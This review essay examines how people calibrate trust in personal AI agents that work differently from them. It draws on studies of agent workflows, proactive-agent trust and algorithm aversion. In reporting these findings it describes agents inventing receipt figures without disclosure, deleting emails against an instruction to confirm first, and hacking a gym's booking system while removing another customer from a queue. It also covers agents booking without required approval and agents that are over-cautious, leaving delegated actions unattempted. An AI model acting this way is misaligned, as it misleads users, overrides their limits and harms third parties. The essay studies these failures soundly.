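# How users calibrate trust in personal AI agents that work differently from them

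## How agents' working methods differ from their users'

The *process gulf* is the gap between how a person would produce a result and how an AI system produces the same one. In *Interactive AI Alignment*, Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) added it to two gulfs that the design researcher Donald Norman had described: the difficulty of working out how to tell a machine what one wants, and the difficulty of working out what state the machine is in afterwards. They added the third because users of an ordinary program choose each operation (delete this word, open that page) and so know the method, whereas users of an AI system describe a result and the system chooses the operations.

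AI systems can differ from people both in the steps they take and in their internal representations, the units they work with. Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, start from random noise and refine it into a picture, which is nothing like how a person draws. A language model handles words as tokens, which are strings of numbers. A personal agent, an AI system that acts in its user's own accounts and files, can differ from its user in both ways. A user might think of her inbox as "people I still owe an answer", while her agent may have only senders, dates and unread flags to sort by. Even if her instruction is clear, the agent may separate two messages that she would group together.

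When an agent works differently from its user, the user needs some way to see its process and some way to steer it. Showing the actual computation would often not help, since a traveller can't learn anything about her train from rows of numbers. Terry's group proposed a *surrogate process*, a simplified account of the work that is produced separately from the machine's actual computation and that the user can read and edit. For a trip, the account might list four steps: find trains that arrive before noon, drop any with two changes, hold the cheapest, and ask before paying. If the user changes "cheapest" to "quietest", the agent translates the edit into whatever searches it actually runs, so she doesn't have to learn its method. The weakness is that the account can diverge from the actual work, and a user who reads only the account cannot tell when it has.

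### What happened when people and agents did the same work

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 people and four agent set-ups doing the same 16 tasks. They present the study as the first direct comparison of human and agent workers across several skills. The tasks are office and coding work, so the findings apply to everyday personal use only by analogy.

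The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, began with the US Department of Labor's database of 923 occupations and kept the 287 in which people do relevant work on a computer. Five recurring skills, which were data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, together cover 71.9% of the daily tasks in those occupations. The 16 test tasks included checking attendance records, modelling stock prices, and designing a logo and a company's web page. A program scored each attempt at several intermediate checkpoints and at the end.

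For each task, the team hired three freelancers with relevant experience and let them use any software they liked, including AI tools. A recorder logged every keystroke and mouse action and took a screenshot with each. The agents were ChatGPT Agent and Manus, both commercial products, and OpenHands, an open-source agent built mainly for coding, which ran once on GPT-4o and once on Claude Sonnet 4. After some cleanup, human recordings averaged 981 actions and agent recordings about 34. Much of that difference comes from how actions are counted, because an agent can enter a whole file in one action while a person types it phrase by phrase.

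Raw clicks show little about method, so the team converted each recording into a workflow, a series of steps, each with a goal. Software cut the recording wherever the screen changed sharply. A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, then merged the pieces that belonged together, wrote a goal for each in plain words, and grouped small steps into larger ones. To compare two workflows, the same model paired up their steps, and the researchers corrected the pairs by hand. They then measured the share of all steps that had a match and the share of matched steps that came in the same order. The model also graded its own goal descriptions, which is less reassuring than using an outside grader, but its grades matched manual checks reasonably well.

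Humans and agents shared 83.0% of their large steps, and the order matched 99.8% of the time. People working without AI matched one another about as closely. The results differed when the researchers compared the smaller steps within each large one.

| Whose workflows | Compared with | Level | Steps in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| People working without AI | each other | large steps | 84.0% |
| Agents | people | large steps | 83.0% |
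| People using AI for single steps | people working without AI | large steps | 76.8% |
| People giving AI the whole task | people working without AI | large steps | 40.3% |
| Agents | people who wrote programs | smaller steps | 34.9% |
| Agents | people who did not | smaller steps | 7.1% |

Wang and colleagues found that agents wrote programs for nearly everything, with a program-use rate of 93.8%. The rate stayed high even for slides and logos, which people made by eye in PowerPoint or a design tool. This held for the general-purpose agents as well as the one built for coding. A user who asked one of these agents for an outline of its work would probably have recognised most of it, but not the use of code for steps she would have done by clicking.

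The 83.0% figure may overstate how closely the agents' work matched people's. The researchers noticed that the plain-language steps often restated the user's instruction, even when the agent had done something else. In one run, the step described a program for extracting data from five receipts, but the agent was making up five entries and exporting them to a spreadsheet. A procedure that matches steps by their labels can count such a step as shared with a person who actually read the receipts. A surrogate process has the same problem if the agent's description of its work follows the request more closely than the work did.

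The table's fourth row shows how using AI changed people's work. Those who gave AI the whole task spent their time reviewing and debugging instead of building, and they took 17.7% longer than people without AI. Those who used AI for a single step kept their usual workflow and finished 24.3% faster. The slowdown is weak evidence because only about three people automated the whole job. About a quarter of the human workflows involved AI, and three quarters of those used it for single steps. The researchers add that people who hand over everything tend to know the task less well beforehand.

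The agents produced worse work than the humans, with success rates 32.5 to 49.5% lower, although most agents carried on to the end of the task. They misread instructions, struggled to convert their files into the formats that people use, and interpreted images poorly. Given photographed bills that any person could read, one agent invented plausible amounts and delivered a finished spreadsheet without mentioning this, even in its own recorded reasoning. Another could not extract figures from company reports that the user had supplied, so it looked for other copies on the web. That might have been harmless with public reports, but the agent would have found no suitable substitute for private documents.

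The agents were faster and cheaper, however. On tasks that both sides completed, they took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 on GPT-4o and $2.39 on Claude Sonnet 4, savings of 96.2% and 90.4%. Those prices exclude the time needed to check the results. The researchers also tried dividing the work between a person and an agent. When a person found the right files for a Manus run that had failed, the agent completed the analysis correctly and 68.7% faster than the person alone.

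One small experiment suggests that the difference in method caused one of the failures but not the other. The team gave an agent a record of how people had handled the bills, opening each one, reading it and copying the figures before going on to the next. The agent followed that procedure and got the task right. The same help made no difference to the agent that could not find its files, probably because it already had the right procedure but lacked the ability to carry it out.

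These agents date from 2025, so their success rates and their trouble with scanned bills may not apply to agents of late 2026. Their habit of writing programs seems more likely to last. The researchers suggest that language models are better at editing symbols than at adjusting pixels, and if so, better models could well rely on code more.

There is some evidence of what people delegate to agents in everyday personal use, but much less of how the agents carry out those tasks. The Indian Express describes a study of hundreds of millions of interactions with Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, between July and October 2025. Personal errands made up 55% of the requests in which the agent took control of the browser or acted on an outside application. People asked it to search for products, edit documents and manage account settings. The users were early adopters, and the counts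 do not show which parts of the agent's method they cared about. Those parts can be sorted into the tools and route, the order and pace, how much the agent asks first, and whether it uses means that the user would have ruled out.

### Tools and route

To add up last year's medical receipts for a tax return, a user might search her mailbox, open each message and type the amounts into a spreadsheet. Her agent might instead write a short program that collects every attachment and totals the figures. The program is probably better if the receipts all look alike, since a bored person might skip one. But it may miss a receipt in a crooked photograph that she would take the time to read.

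People who work on screen see each change as they make it, and Wang and colleagues observed that they needed fewer separate checks for that reason. When work is done through programs, nobody sees the changes until they open the result. Most of the agents checked their output by confirming that a file existed or looking at its content, but this is different from watching the page while working, as a person does.

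Knowing how one agent works is of limited use in predicting how another will. For the company web page, one agent drew an image with a basic graphics library, another wrote HTML, a third called an image generator, and Manus used a program its developer had designed specially. The method also affected the result. Two out of three human designers made a page that also worked on phones and tablets, while every agent made one for laptops only. In a household, an agent working this way might make a party invitation that looks fine on the host's computer but displays badly on the guests' phones.

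### Order and pace

An agent planning a weekend away might book a non-refundable hotel before finding a train, while the user would have booked the train first. The office study found almost no difference in the order of steps, but the steps in its tasks tend to have a fixed order. For example, data has to be cleaned before it is charted. The order of steps in errands is more flexible, so the study's 99.8% figure is weak evidence about them.

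The measured difference in pace between agents and people is large. Someone clearing four hundred old emails over an evening might notice at the thirtieth message that the "newsletters" include the ones from her daughter's school. An agent could finish all four hundred before she had looked at the first. The human workers in the study often reread the instructions in the middle of a long task, but the agents did not. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations, that people forget details and that rereading clarifies what the next step is meant to be. If the second is right, the slow worker's pauses are useful, and a faster method needs to include them somewhere else.

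### How much the agent asks first

An agent can prepare material, suggest an action, or carry the action out. For each errand, users expect the agent to stop at a particular stage, usually without saying which. If a friend proposes dinner on Friday, for example, the user would ask her partner before answering, but the agent sees an empty evening in the calendar and accepts. The agent used ordinary tools in an ordinary order, but it went one stage further than she would have gone without consulting anyone.

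Agents also differ from each other in how often they ask for approval. In the office study, Manus stopped to confirm or seek approval 12.5 to 37.5% more often than the other agents. Asking more often is not clearly better, since an agent that asks about everything saves its user little effort. Research cited in a Wharton School guide, which The Indian Express summarises, suggests that people are most willing to adopt agents with moderate freedom to decide, because agents with too little seem less useful and agents with too much make people feel they have lost control. Some products show a plan and wait for approval before they start.

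Agents do not always keep to the limits their users set. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI security researcher at Meta, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her crowded inbox to delete or archive, and told it to confirm before acting. OpenClaw is software that connects an AI model to a person's email, calendar, messages and payment services and lets it act there. ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails* (2026), drawing on her own posts, reports that the agent began deleting messages anyway and ignored the commands to stop that she sent from her phone, so she had to run to her computer. The agent's speed made the problem worse, because the run took about as long as the time she had to correct it.

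### Means the user would have ruled out

The most discussed everyday case of an agent using means its user had never imagined happened in Melbourne. Andrew Bird, who works in the AI industry, used OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He sent it errands over WhatsApp and had already let it manage his email and calendar and book restaurants, according to A1.ro's *Un agent AI a spart sistemul unei săli de sport*, a Romanian retelling of the BBC's report. Then he asked it to book him into a gym class that was often full. The agent found a security flaw in the booking software and reserved classes months ahead, well past the gym's limit.

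Bird next asked whether the agent could move him up a waiting list. According to the fullest account, Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent removed the customer at the head of the queue, described this as a test, and reported that Bird had moved from fourth place to third. When he told it to put the other person back, it replied that it could not. He later had it write to the software provider about the flaw.

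The broadcaster ABC broke the story on 10 August 2026, but the AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* page dates the events to 30 April. Nearly everything known about them comes from Bird, who has deleted the blog post in which he first described them and has not explained why. Sceptical readers seized on the fact that his company sells AI products to other businesses, Information Age reports. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) noted that neither Anthropic nor the maker of the booking software had responded to requests for comment. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called the episode Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, but that description is not independent confirmation. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, found the story believable and told Information Age that any comparable agent software could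 do the same, though he added that the latest models from the leading developers usually refuse. The case is good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government agency responsible for cyber security, published a notice the day after ABC's report and took its facts from that report. ASD (2026) classed the episode as *specification gaming*, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves the stated goal but conflicts with what the user meant. Niusha Shafiabady, a computing professor interviewed by Information Age, also called it an alignment failure, but she saw the greater risk in fragile systems like the gym's, which had let one customer cancel another's booking long before any agent was involved.

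Engadget's writer doubted that Bird could have prevented this with a better instruction, since he would have had to ask for a gym class without any hacking and without anyone losing a place in the queue. People leave out such conditions because a human helper would take them for granted. By most accounts, Bird had also only asked *whether* the agent could move him up, and it did so instead of just answering, using a means he would have refused.

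Bird's limits were not obvious in advance either. He went on to the waiting list after hearing about the early bookings, but he tried to reverse the removal of another person. A stricter user might have stopped at the first message. The gym might well have objected to both, and the customer who lost a place had no say in what Bird's agent could do. "The bot was not malicious. It was helpful," Bird wrote in the deleted post, quoted in OODA Loop's *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot*.

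The agent that invented bill amounts in the office study also used a method that nobody asking for a table of expenses would accept. Bird's agent told him what it had done in a message he could read on his phone, but the agent in the office study handed over a tidy spreadsheet. Its user would have had to compare the spreadsheet with the photographs line by line to discover the made-up numbers.

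## Why a different method lowers trust even when the result is right

An unexpected method can lower a user's trust in an agent even when the result is right. Trust is her confidence in the agent and her willingness to depend on it. It differs from reliance, which is what she actually lets the agent do and how much of it she leaves unchecked. A user may distrust an agent and keep using it because she has no time to do the work herself.

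Suppose a user asks her agent to move a dental appointment to Thursday afternoon. She expects it to write to the receptionist, as she would. Instead it cancels the old appointment on the clinic's website and then books a new one for Thursday at three. She has the appointment she wanted, but she learns from two automatic emails that for a minute she had none. She will probably look for a reason. Perhaps the agent knew that the receptionist takes two days to answer, or perhaps it didn't notice that cancelling first was risky.

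Her conclusion depends on why she thinks the agent used a different method. Her opinion of its competence may rise if she thinks it found a faster way, but it falls if she thinks the agent overlooked the risk, though perhaps only for tasks that carry such a risk. If she had told it to stay off the clinic's website, she also learns that it doesn't always follow instructions, which matters for every task she gives it. Because she found out by chance, from an email, she may also wonder what else the agent does without her knowing.

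*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) separates beliefs in a similar way, using a breakdown of trust from older research into five parts: understandability (the user can predict what the system will do), technical competence, reliability, personal attachment, and faith that the system will cope with situations nobody has tried it in. A surprising method counts against understandability whatever the result, because the user has just failed to predict it. Faith is closest to the worry about unseen work, since in both cases she has no observations to go on. This account of the user's reasoning is plausible, but the experiments mostly measure what people saw and how much they trusted the agent afterwards, not the reasoning in between.

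### A week of correct results

Oh and colleagues study *proactive* agents, which start work without a request. The researchers use *intervention depth* to mean how far such an agent goes without being asked. Their trust ratings cover only this aspect of how an agent works, not its tools, route or order of steps.

The participants were 24 students and six working professionals. All 30 used language models at least four days a week, and 26 had used agents before. Instead of using a real agent, they read scenarios about errands and work and imagined that they were the user. Four of the 14 scenarios were logs of a simulated week, about study sessions, grocery shopping, deliveries and preparing a workshop. Depending on the log, the agent always went as far as the user wanted, kept suggesting when the user had told it to go ahead, kept acting when the user had asked to approve things first, or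 did well on some days and badly on others. The content and outcome of every task were correct.

In one log, a user who keeps putting off revision for her after-work language class connects an agent to the class app and her calendar so that it can book 15-minute review sessions. On Day 1 she tells it to always get her confirmation before adding anything. On Day 2 the app posts a new unit. The agent proposes a session for 20:00 the next evening, says it hasn't changed anything yet, and books the session once she agrees. She repeats her rule on Day 3. On Day 4 another unit appears, and the agent books a session for 19:30 the next evening without asking, then tells her what it has done. The slot was free, and the agent changed nothing else in the calendar.

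Participants rated their trust after Days 2, 4 and 7, from 1 ("do not trust at all") to 5 ("trust completely"). They also rated whether it had been appropriate for the agent to ask first or go ahead. When an agent that had respected the user's preference went against it, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points at the next rating. When an agent that had gone against the preference respected it again, trust rose by 1.27 points. Trust changed less when the agent repeated its behaviour, rising by 0.17 points when it respected the preference a second time and falling by 0.44 when it went against the preference a second time.

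Some participants read a log in which the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again. Their average trust fell from 4.43 at the start to 3.43 at the end, even though they rated the appropriateness of the agent's last action 4.71 out of 5. The sample was small, however. These three averages, as rounded, are possible only if the number of raters was a multiple of seven, so not all 30 participants can have rated this sequence, and as few as seven may have.

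Participants' comments fit the idea that they were revising their beliefs about whether the agent would obey and how it would behave in future. One saw no major harm in the agent's actions but trusted it less because it had not done things the way the user asked. After the agent had returned to good behaviour, another wrote that "there is no guarantee it will not repeat the earlier behavior".

A user also learns more about an agent when it breaks an instruction than when it follows one, which may be part of why trust was harder to regain. Suppose she thinks her agent is 90% likely to be careful, forgetting to ask once in a hundred times, and 10% likely to be careless, forgetting once in five. If it then acts without asking, the chance that it is careful drops to about 31%, because a careless agent is twenty times as likely to forget. If it asks properly the next time, the chance rises only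 to about 36%, since even a careless agent asks four times out of five. She would need to see about fourteen proper requests in a row to get back to 90%. Points on a trust scale aren't probabilities, but by this standard the participants were rather forgiving, because one good action restored about two thirds of the trust lost after one bad action.

Asking for approval when the user had said not to also lowered trust. One participant stopped trusting an agent after it did this twice. But in a separate set of comparisons, people minded needless requests less when they had to weigh them against the quality of the work. In one comparison, an agent booked the language session without permission but included everything the user wanted in the notes, while another asked first but left out the translation of one phrase. When the user had required approval, participants chose the agent that asked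 first but did flawed work 68.3% of the time. When the user had told the agent to go ahead on its own, they chose flawed work done without asking only 15.0% of the time, and otherwise preferred complete work from an agent that asked needlessly. This seems reasonable, since an unwanted question takes a moment to answer.

### How often agents stop where the user wants

Oh and colleagues also tested how well current agents choose their intervention depth. They built a simulated environment, Proactivity-Gym, with ten scenarios that cover a mixture of work and everyday tasks and each last 7 to 10 simulated days. Each scenario has three versions of its simulated user, who differ in how much they delegate. For example, when an agent has found a suitable monitor and cable for £160, one user lets it place the order, another lets it save a purchase plan but wants to approve the order, and the third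 wants to approve even the saved plan. They ran nine models inside three kinds of agent software (Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw), which gave 23 combinations, and ran each combination 90 times.

The table shows some of the results. The last column is the average of ratings from two other language models, which read the records and judged how far the user would trust the agent.

| Model and agent software | Quality of work (0–100) | Matched the user's preferred depth | Trust, as rated by AI judges (1–5) |
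|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B, Codex | 14.4 | 44.0% | 2.13 |
| Gemma 4 12B, Codex | 18.8 | 35.5% | 2.96 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, OpenClaw | 57.4 | 51.6% | 3.95 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 67.4 | 50.5% | 4.15 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 62.7 | 54.3% | 4.35 |

No combination matched the user's preference much more than half the time. Claude Opus 5 did far better work than the smallest Qwen model, but was only slightly better at stopping where the user wanted. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning in these runs. Setting it to the maximum for GPT 5.6 Sol in Codex raised the quality of its work from 50.0 to 58.9, but raised its match with the user's preference only from 51.2% to 53.9%. More capable agents may therefore keep surprising users with where they stop, at least until developers train them directly to match users' preferences.

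Most of the mismatches were on the cautious side. When the user had delegated the action, the agents finished without validly attempting it in 77.2% of cases, and even Claude Opus 5 did so in 46.0%. But agents can be too cautious on average and still occasionally overstep badly. Summer Yue's agent, for example, deleted emails that she had told it only to make suggestions about.

The mismatches barely affected the AI judges' ratings. The judges gave Claude Opus 5 average marks of 4.72 for understandability and 4.60 for competence, although it matched the user's preference in only 52.4% of tasks across both kinds of software. Their trust ratings followed the quality of the work (a correlation of 0.70) much more closely than the match in depth (0.23). Oh and colleagues contrast this with the sharp falls among their human participants. The contrast is probably real, but the two groups read different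 material. The people read short logs in which the only fault was a breach of the user's preference. The judges read long records with many other faults, and most of the mismatches they saw were of the cautious kind that people also tend to excuse. Still, a developer who uses such judges to estimate how much users will trust an agent could easily miss the problem.

### Breaking an instruction and having a different habit

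The participants in the human study did not have their own calendars at stake. They knew or could guess what the researchers were interested in, because each page asked whether the agent had been right to check first. The page for Day 4 reminded them of the trust rating they had given on Day 2, which may have encouraged them to give a different one. A real user who glanced at a correctly booked session between two meetings might hardly notice that the agent had not asked her.

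A more serious limit is that the agent broke an explicit rule, which the user had stated twice. The fall of 1.86 points therefore combines the effects of an unexpected method and of disobedience, and the study can't separate them. Another result hints that disobedience caused most of the fall. Participants also said how they personally would want the agent to handle such tasks. When comparing agents whose work was equally good, they chose the one that followed the user's request in 85.7% of cases when the request matched their own preference, and in 90.6% when it didn't. They seem to have judged the agents by the user's request rather than their own habits. This is to be expected, because the questionnaire asked them to judge on behalf of someone else, so it doesn't show that habits are unimportant to people using their own agents.

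*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) offers evidence about how people react to a different method when the agent has broken no instruction. People played the card game Hanabi with two kinds of AI teammate without being told which was which. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Hanabi players work together to stack cards in order, but each can see only the other players' cards and may give only limited hints. One teammate, SmartBot, followed rules that people had written. The other, Other-Play, had learned the game by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. There was no statistical difference between the scores, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure and generally disliked Other-Play. OpenGov Asia reports that all 29 participants preferred SmartBot.

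A method that people find hard to work with can put them off even when it does just as well and breaks no rule. But a Hanabi player needs to understand her teammate in a way that the user of a personal agent often doesn't. She can't see her own cards, so she has to work out why her teammate gave a hint before she can use it. The user with the dental appointment could have ignored the agent's method if the clinic had not emailed her. The finding probably applies better to tasks that the user and agent do together, such as planning a trip over several days, than to errands the agent finishes alone.

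A later experiment with 241 people also suggests that people respond to more than results in an AI teammate. *In Pursuit Of Predictive Models Of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* reports that the team's final score predicted people's preferences less well than certain measures of the AI's play, including how varied its actions were.

Oh and colleagues' questions about timing suggest the same thing, although they measured whether people would accept help, not whether they trusted the agent. Only 26.7% of responses accepted correct help that competed with the user's current work for computing power or a usage allowance. When the agent did the work overnight instead, 97.8% accepted it, even if they would have to correct it in the morning. Much of that difference is due to the interruption. But 64.4% still preferred the overnight option when immediate help would have delayed nothing and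 taken ten minutes to review. Not everyone who preferred immediate help was in a hurry. One participant wanted to be able to correct the agent partway through if it took a wrong direction, which users can't do while they are asleep.

### Trust after visible errors

Researchers have studied errors in results for much longer than breaches of method. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five laboratory and online studies with more than 2,300 people. Participants predicted how well business students had done, or how US states ranked by number of departing air passengers, and a statistical model made the same predictions. Some participants first saw the model's predictions alongside the true answers, some made their own predictions and saw how those turned out, some saw both, and some saw neither. In four of the studies, participants then chose whether to stake a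 bonus on the model or on a human forecaster, either themselves or someone else. In the fifth, everyone saw both sets of predictions before choosing.

The model was the better choice in every study. On the air-passenger task, the human forecasters' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Yet people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Of those who saw both the model's and a human's predictions, 83% had seen the model do better, yet the group was still among the least likely to choose it. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing a human forecaster's larger errors significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one of the four studies that tested this.

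Dietvorst and colleagues called this tendency *algorithm aversion*. It differs from the reaction to the language-class agent because participants were put off by the model's visible mistakes and never saw it change its method or disobey anyone. Other researchers use the term more loosely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, counts any failure to follow correct algorithmic advice as aversion, whether or not the person has seen the algorithm err. By that definition, the rate of aversion was about 45% in both groups, higher than each group's rate of following wrong advice.

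Conversational AI doesn't always meet this resistance. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with an adviser, and then answered those five again. In the experiment that compared AI advisers with human ones, participants went along with the AI 83% of the time and with the person 65%. A good record also helped the AI more than the human adviser. Reliance on the AI started high and fell only when people saw that it was wrong.

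People noticed that an AI was wrong only if someone told them the right answers. With this feedback, they followed the AI 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, they followed the AI that had always been right 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. Users may therefore trust an agent just as much after an error that nobody points out.

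A user needs no outside source to notice a breach of method, because she already knows what she told the agent to do. The student in the language class, for example, knew she hadn't approved the session that appeared on her calendar. Trust can therefore fall after a harmless breach and stay high after a harmful error. A user who received the spreadsheet of invented bill amounts and did not check it would have had no reason to trust the agent less.

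### When a mistake is put right

An error corrected before it does any damage is closer to the language-class case, since the final result is right. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, tested this with 157 people who played students planning their courses with a human adviser. For some, the adviser at first failed to notice that a chosen course was not allowed. Depending on the version, the adviser then found the mistake in a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the plan, or had an AI assistant step in automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule and could not check it independently.

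People who saw the adviser make a mistake trusted it less, even though the final schedule was correct. In the version without AI, people who saw no mistake rated the adviser's trustworthiness at 84.6 out of 100 on average, while those who saw one rated it at 63.9. They also said they were less likely to use the same adviser again, at 4.4 compared with 6.4 on a seven-point scale. The drops seemed smaller when an AI was involved, especially an automatic one, but the researchers found no statistically reliable difference between the versions, though they could have missed a small one with a sample of this size.

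Participants rated the AI assistant about the same whether it had corrected a mistake or found nothing to correct. Kim and colleagues point out that their AI was always right and never explained itself, so participants had little basis for judging it. A human made the mistake, which also limits the comparison with personal agents. But if people judge agents the same way, adding a second system to catch an agent's mistakes would correct the result but do little for the user's trust in the agent.

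Participants also rated the adviser's expertise, integrity and goodwill separately. In the version without AI, the mistake lowered the expertise rating by about one point out of seven, integrity by 0.6 and goodwill by 0.4, so people seem to have treated it mainly as a sign of limited ability. An agent that ignores a clear instruction would probably lose more on integrity, or on whatever equivalent people apply to software, and the loss would probably extend to all kinds of task. A user whose agent misreads a train timetable can stop asking it about trains, but that doesn't help if she thinks it ignores her instructions.

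The proactive-agents study can't settle this, because participants gave a single trust rating that covered all five parts. They also didn't rate their trust after a wrong result, so there is no figure to compare with the fall of 1.86 points. A direct test would need another version of the language-class log, in which the agent asks properly on Day 4, gets the user's approval, and then books the session for the wrong evening.

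## When an unfamiliar method is a reason to rely less

A user who trusts her agent less because it used a method she would not have chosen may be responding to a real warning about the quality of its work, or penalising a harmless habit. To tell which, she needs to know how often the agent uses that method when it gets things wrong compared with when it gets them right.

### How far her estimate should fall

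Suppose the agent has added up last year's medical receipts, and the user thinks the total is 90% likely to be right. She then learns that it wrote a program to collect the figures instead of opening the messages one by one. Suppose it does this in 60% of runs with a wrong total and 30% of runs with a right one. Out of 1,000 runs, 900 would be right and 270 of those would use a program, while 100 would be wrong and 60 of those would use one. The total is therefore right in 270 of the 330 program runs, so her estimate should fall from 90% to about 82%.

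If the agent uses programs equally often in good and bad runs, her estimate stays at 90%, however odd the method looks to her. For example, if it uses them in 30% of both, 270 of the 300 program runs are right. Bayes' rule, the general formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the same answers using odds. She starts at 9 to 1 that the total is right. If the agent uses programs in 30% of good runs and 60% of bad ones, she multiplies by 30/60 and gets 4.5 to 1. Her odds would fall to even if the method were nine times as common in bad runs as in good ones. If the agent used programs in 60% of its good runs and 30% of its bad ones, her estimate should rise to about 95%.

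A user rarely knows these percentages, and she can easily substitute how often she would use the method herself. The agents in the office study wrote programs for almost everything, so she would learn little from seeing one do so again. Even if it used programs in 94% of its good runs and all of its bad ones, her estimate that this run was good would fall only from 90% to 89%. She can learn more from a departure from the agent's own habits. If it normally opens every attachment and this time opened none, she has a better reason to check the total carefully.

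Some methods are suspicious because agents tend to turn to them after a failure. In the office study, for example, one agent searched the web for company reports only after failing with the user's own copies. Such workarounds are probably more common in bad runs, and a user can guess this without statistics. Writing a program to add up figures has no such link with failure, and neither did the unapproved actions in the study by Oh and colleagues, where every result was correct.

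### Reviewing work done by an unfamiliar method

An unfamiliar method can make an agent less safe to use even if the agent is just as accurate, because the user may catch fewer of its mistakes. The value of a review is the chance that the work is wrong, times the share of errors the user would catch (*d*), times the cost of an error, minus the cost of reviewing. Suppose the agent is wrong 10% of the time, a mistake costs £200, and a review takes £8 worth of the user's time. If she would catch 80% of errors when she knows the method and 30% when she doesn't, a review gains her £8 on average with the familiar method and loses her £2 with the unfamiliar one.

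| Average cost per task | Familiar method (*d* = 0.8) | Unfamiliar method (*d* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, if she doesn't review | £20 | £20 |
| Errors that a review prevents | £16 | £6 |
| Remaining errors plus the review | £12 | £22 |

With the familiar method, reviewing cuts the average cost from £20 to £12. With the unfamiliar one, it raises the cost to £22, so she would do better to skip the review and accept £20. If doing the job herself would cost £15, she should delegate it when the agent uses the familiar method and do it herself when the agent uses the unfamiliar one, even though the agent is equally accurate with both.

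These values of *d* are invented, and there is little direct evidence about how much an unfamiliar method lowers *d*. *Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a paper calling for AI that reasons as its users do, argues that people probably find familiar reasoning easier to understand, but acknowledges that nobody has tested this directly. It cites neuroscience research suggesting that people interpret others' thinking by comparing it with their own, so that judging an unfamiliar approach takes extra effort. It also cites a study in which experts struggled with AI explanations that did not follow the reasoning practices of their field.

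The effect should also depend on whether the user needs to understand the method to check the result. Terry and colleagues note that a user can often judge a generated picture fairly easily, whereas no general procedure can determine whether any given program is correct. Even experts may be unable to verify a result. Twelve referees spent four years on a machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and concluded that they could not certify it. Receipts are usually easier to check. If the user's insurer sends an annual statement, she can compare the totals and ignore the program. Without a statement, she would have to read the code or redo the work, so not knowing the method would matter much more.

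### Damage done along the way

A method can also be a reason for caution even when the result is right. Suppose the agent could not read some of the receipts and uploaded them to a free conversion website. The total may be correct, but the user's medical details are now on a server she doesn't control. Rechecking the total or trusting the agent's arithmetic less wouldn't fix this. She needs to stop the agent from sending her files to outside services. Similarly, the gym agent in Melbourne, by its user's account, moved him up the queue by removing another customer.

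A user also has reason to be cautious when an agent breaks an instruction, even if no harm follows, as when it moves a dental appointment through a website she had ruled out. But if she dislikes the website and had never ruled it out, and the agent took no risks there, she can state her preference now without trusting the agent any less.

### How similarity affects trust and use

People tend to favour systems that resemble them, even when the resemblance does not make those systems more accurate. The evidence comes from surveys, laboratory experiments and online experiments, none of which let an agent act in a participant's own accounts.

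Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, compared machine advisers that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. They first asked 305 people to judge 50 cases each. One group guessed whether someone in a photograph was over 21, another whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and another whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet again. They then built the advisers by taking the correct answers and changing some of them. A human-like adviser was wrong on the cases people most often got wrong, an anti-human-like adviser was wrong on the cases they most often got right, and a third adviser made its errors at random.

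Another 596 people judged each case, saw the advice, and could then change their answer. For each of the first 25 cases, they learned the correct answer, so they could get to know the adviser. For the other 25, they got no feedback but gained or lost ten cents per answer.

Participants rated the human-like adviser as more useful, accurate and predictable than the anti-human-like one. When an adviser disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 43% of the time if it was human-like and 26% of the time if it was anti-human-like. But the anti-human-like adviser disagreed with them in 57% of cases, compared with 26% for the human-like one, so it changed more answers overall. It also improved participants' accuracy slightly more.

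Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found no evidence that similarity helps people tell good advice from bad, and their estimates suggest that it may hurt. Participants gave up a right answer for the human-like adviser's wrong one about 34% of the time, compared with about 12% for the anti-human-like adviser. They also took less of the anti-human-like adviser's good advice (36% compared with 47%), but that difference is smaller. These results make sense because the anti-human-like adviser made its mistakes on easy cases, where people could see them.

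An unfamiliar method can therefore raise or lower *d*. A user may catch more errors if they are ones she would never make, but fewer if finding them means following a method she doesn't know. The experiment tested only the first effect, since participants never saw how the advisers reached their answers. Its advisers were also deliberately extreme, and real systems probably fall in between.

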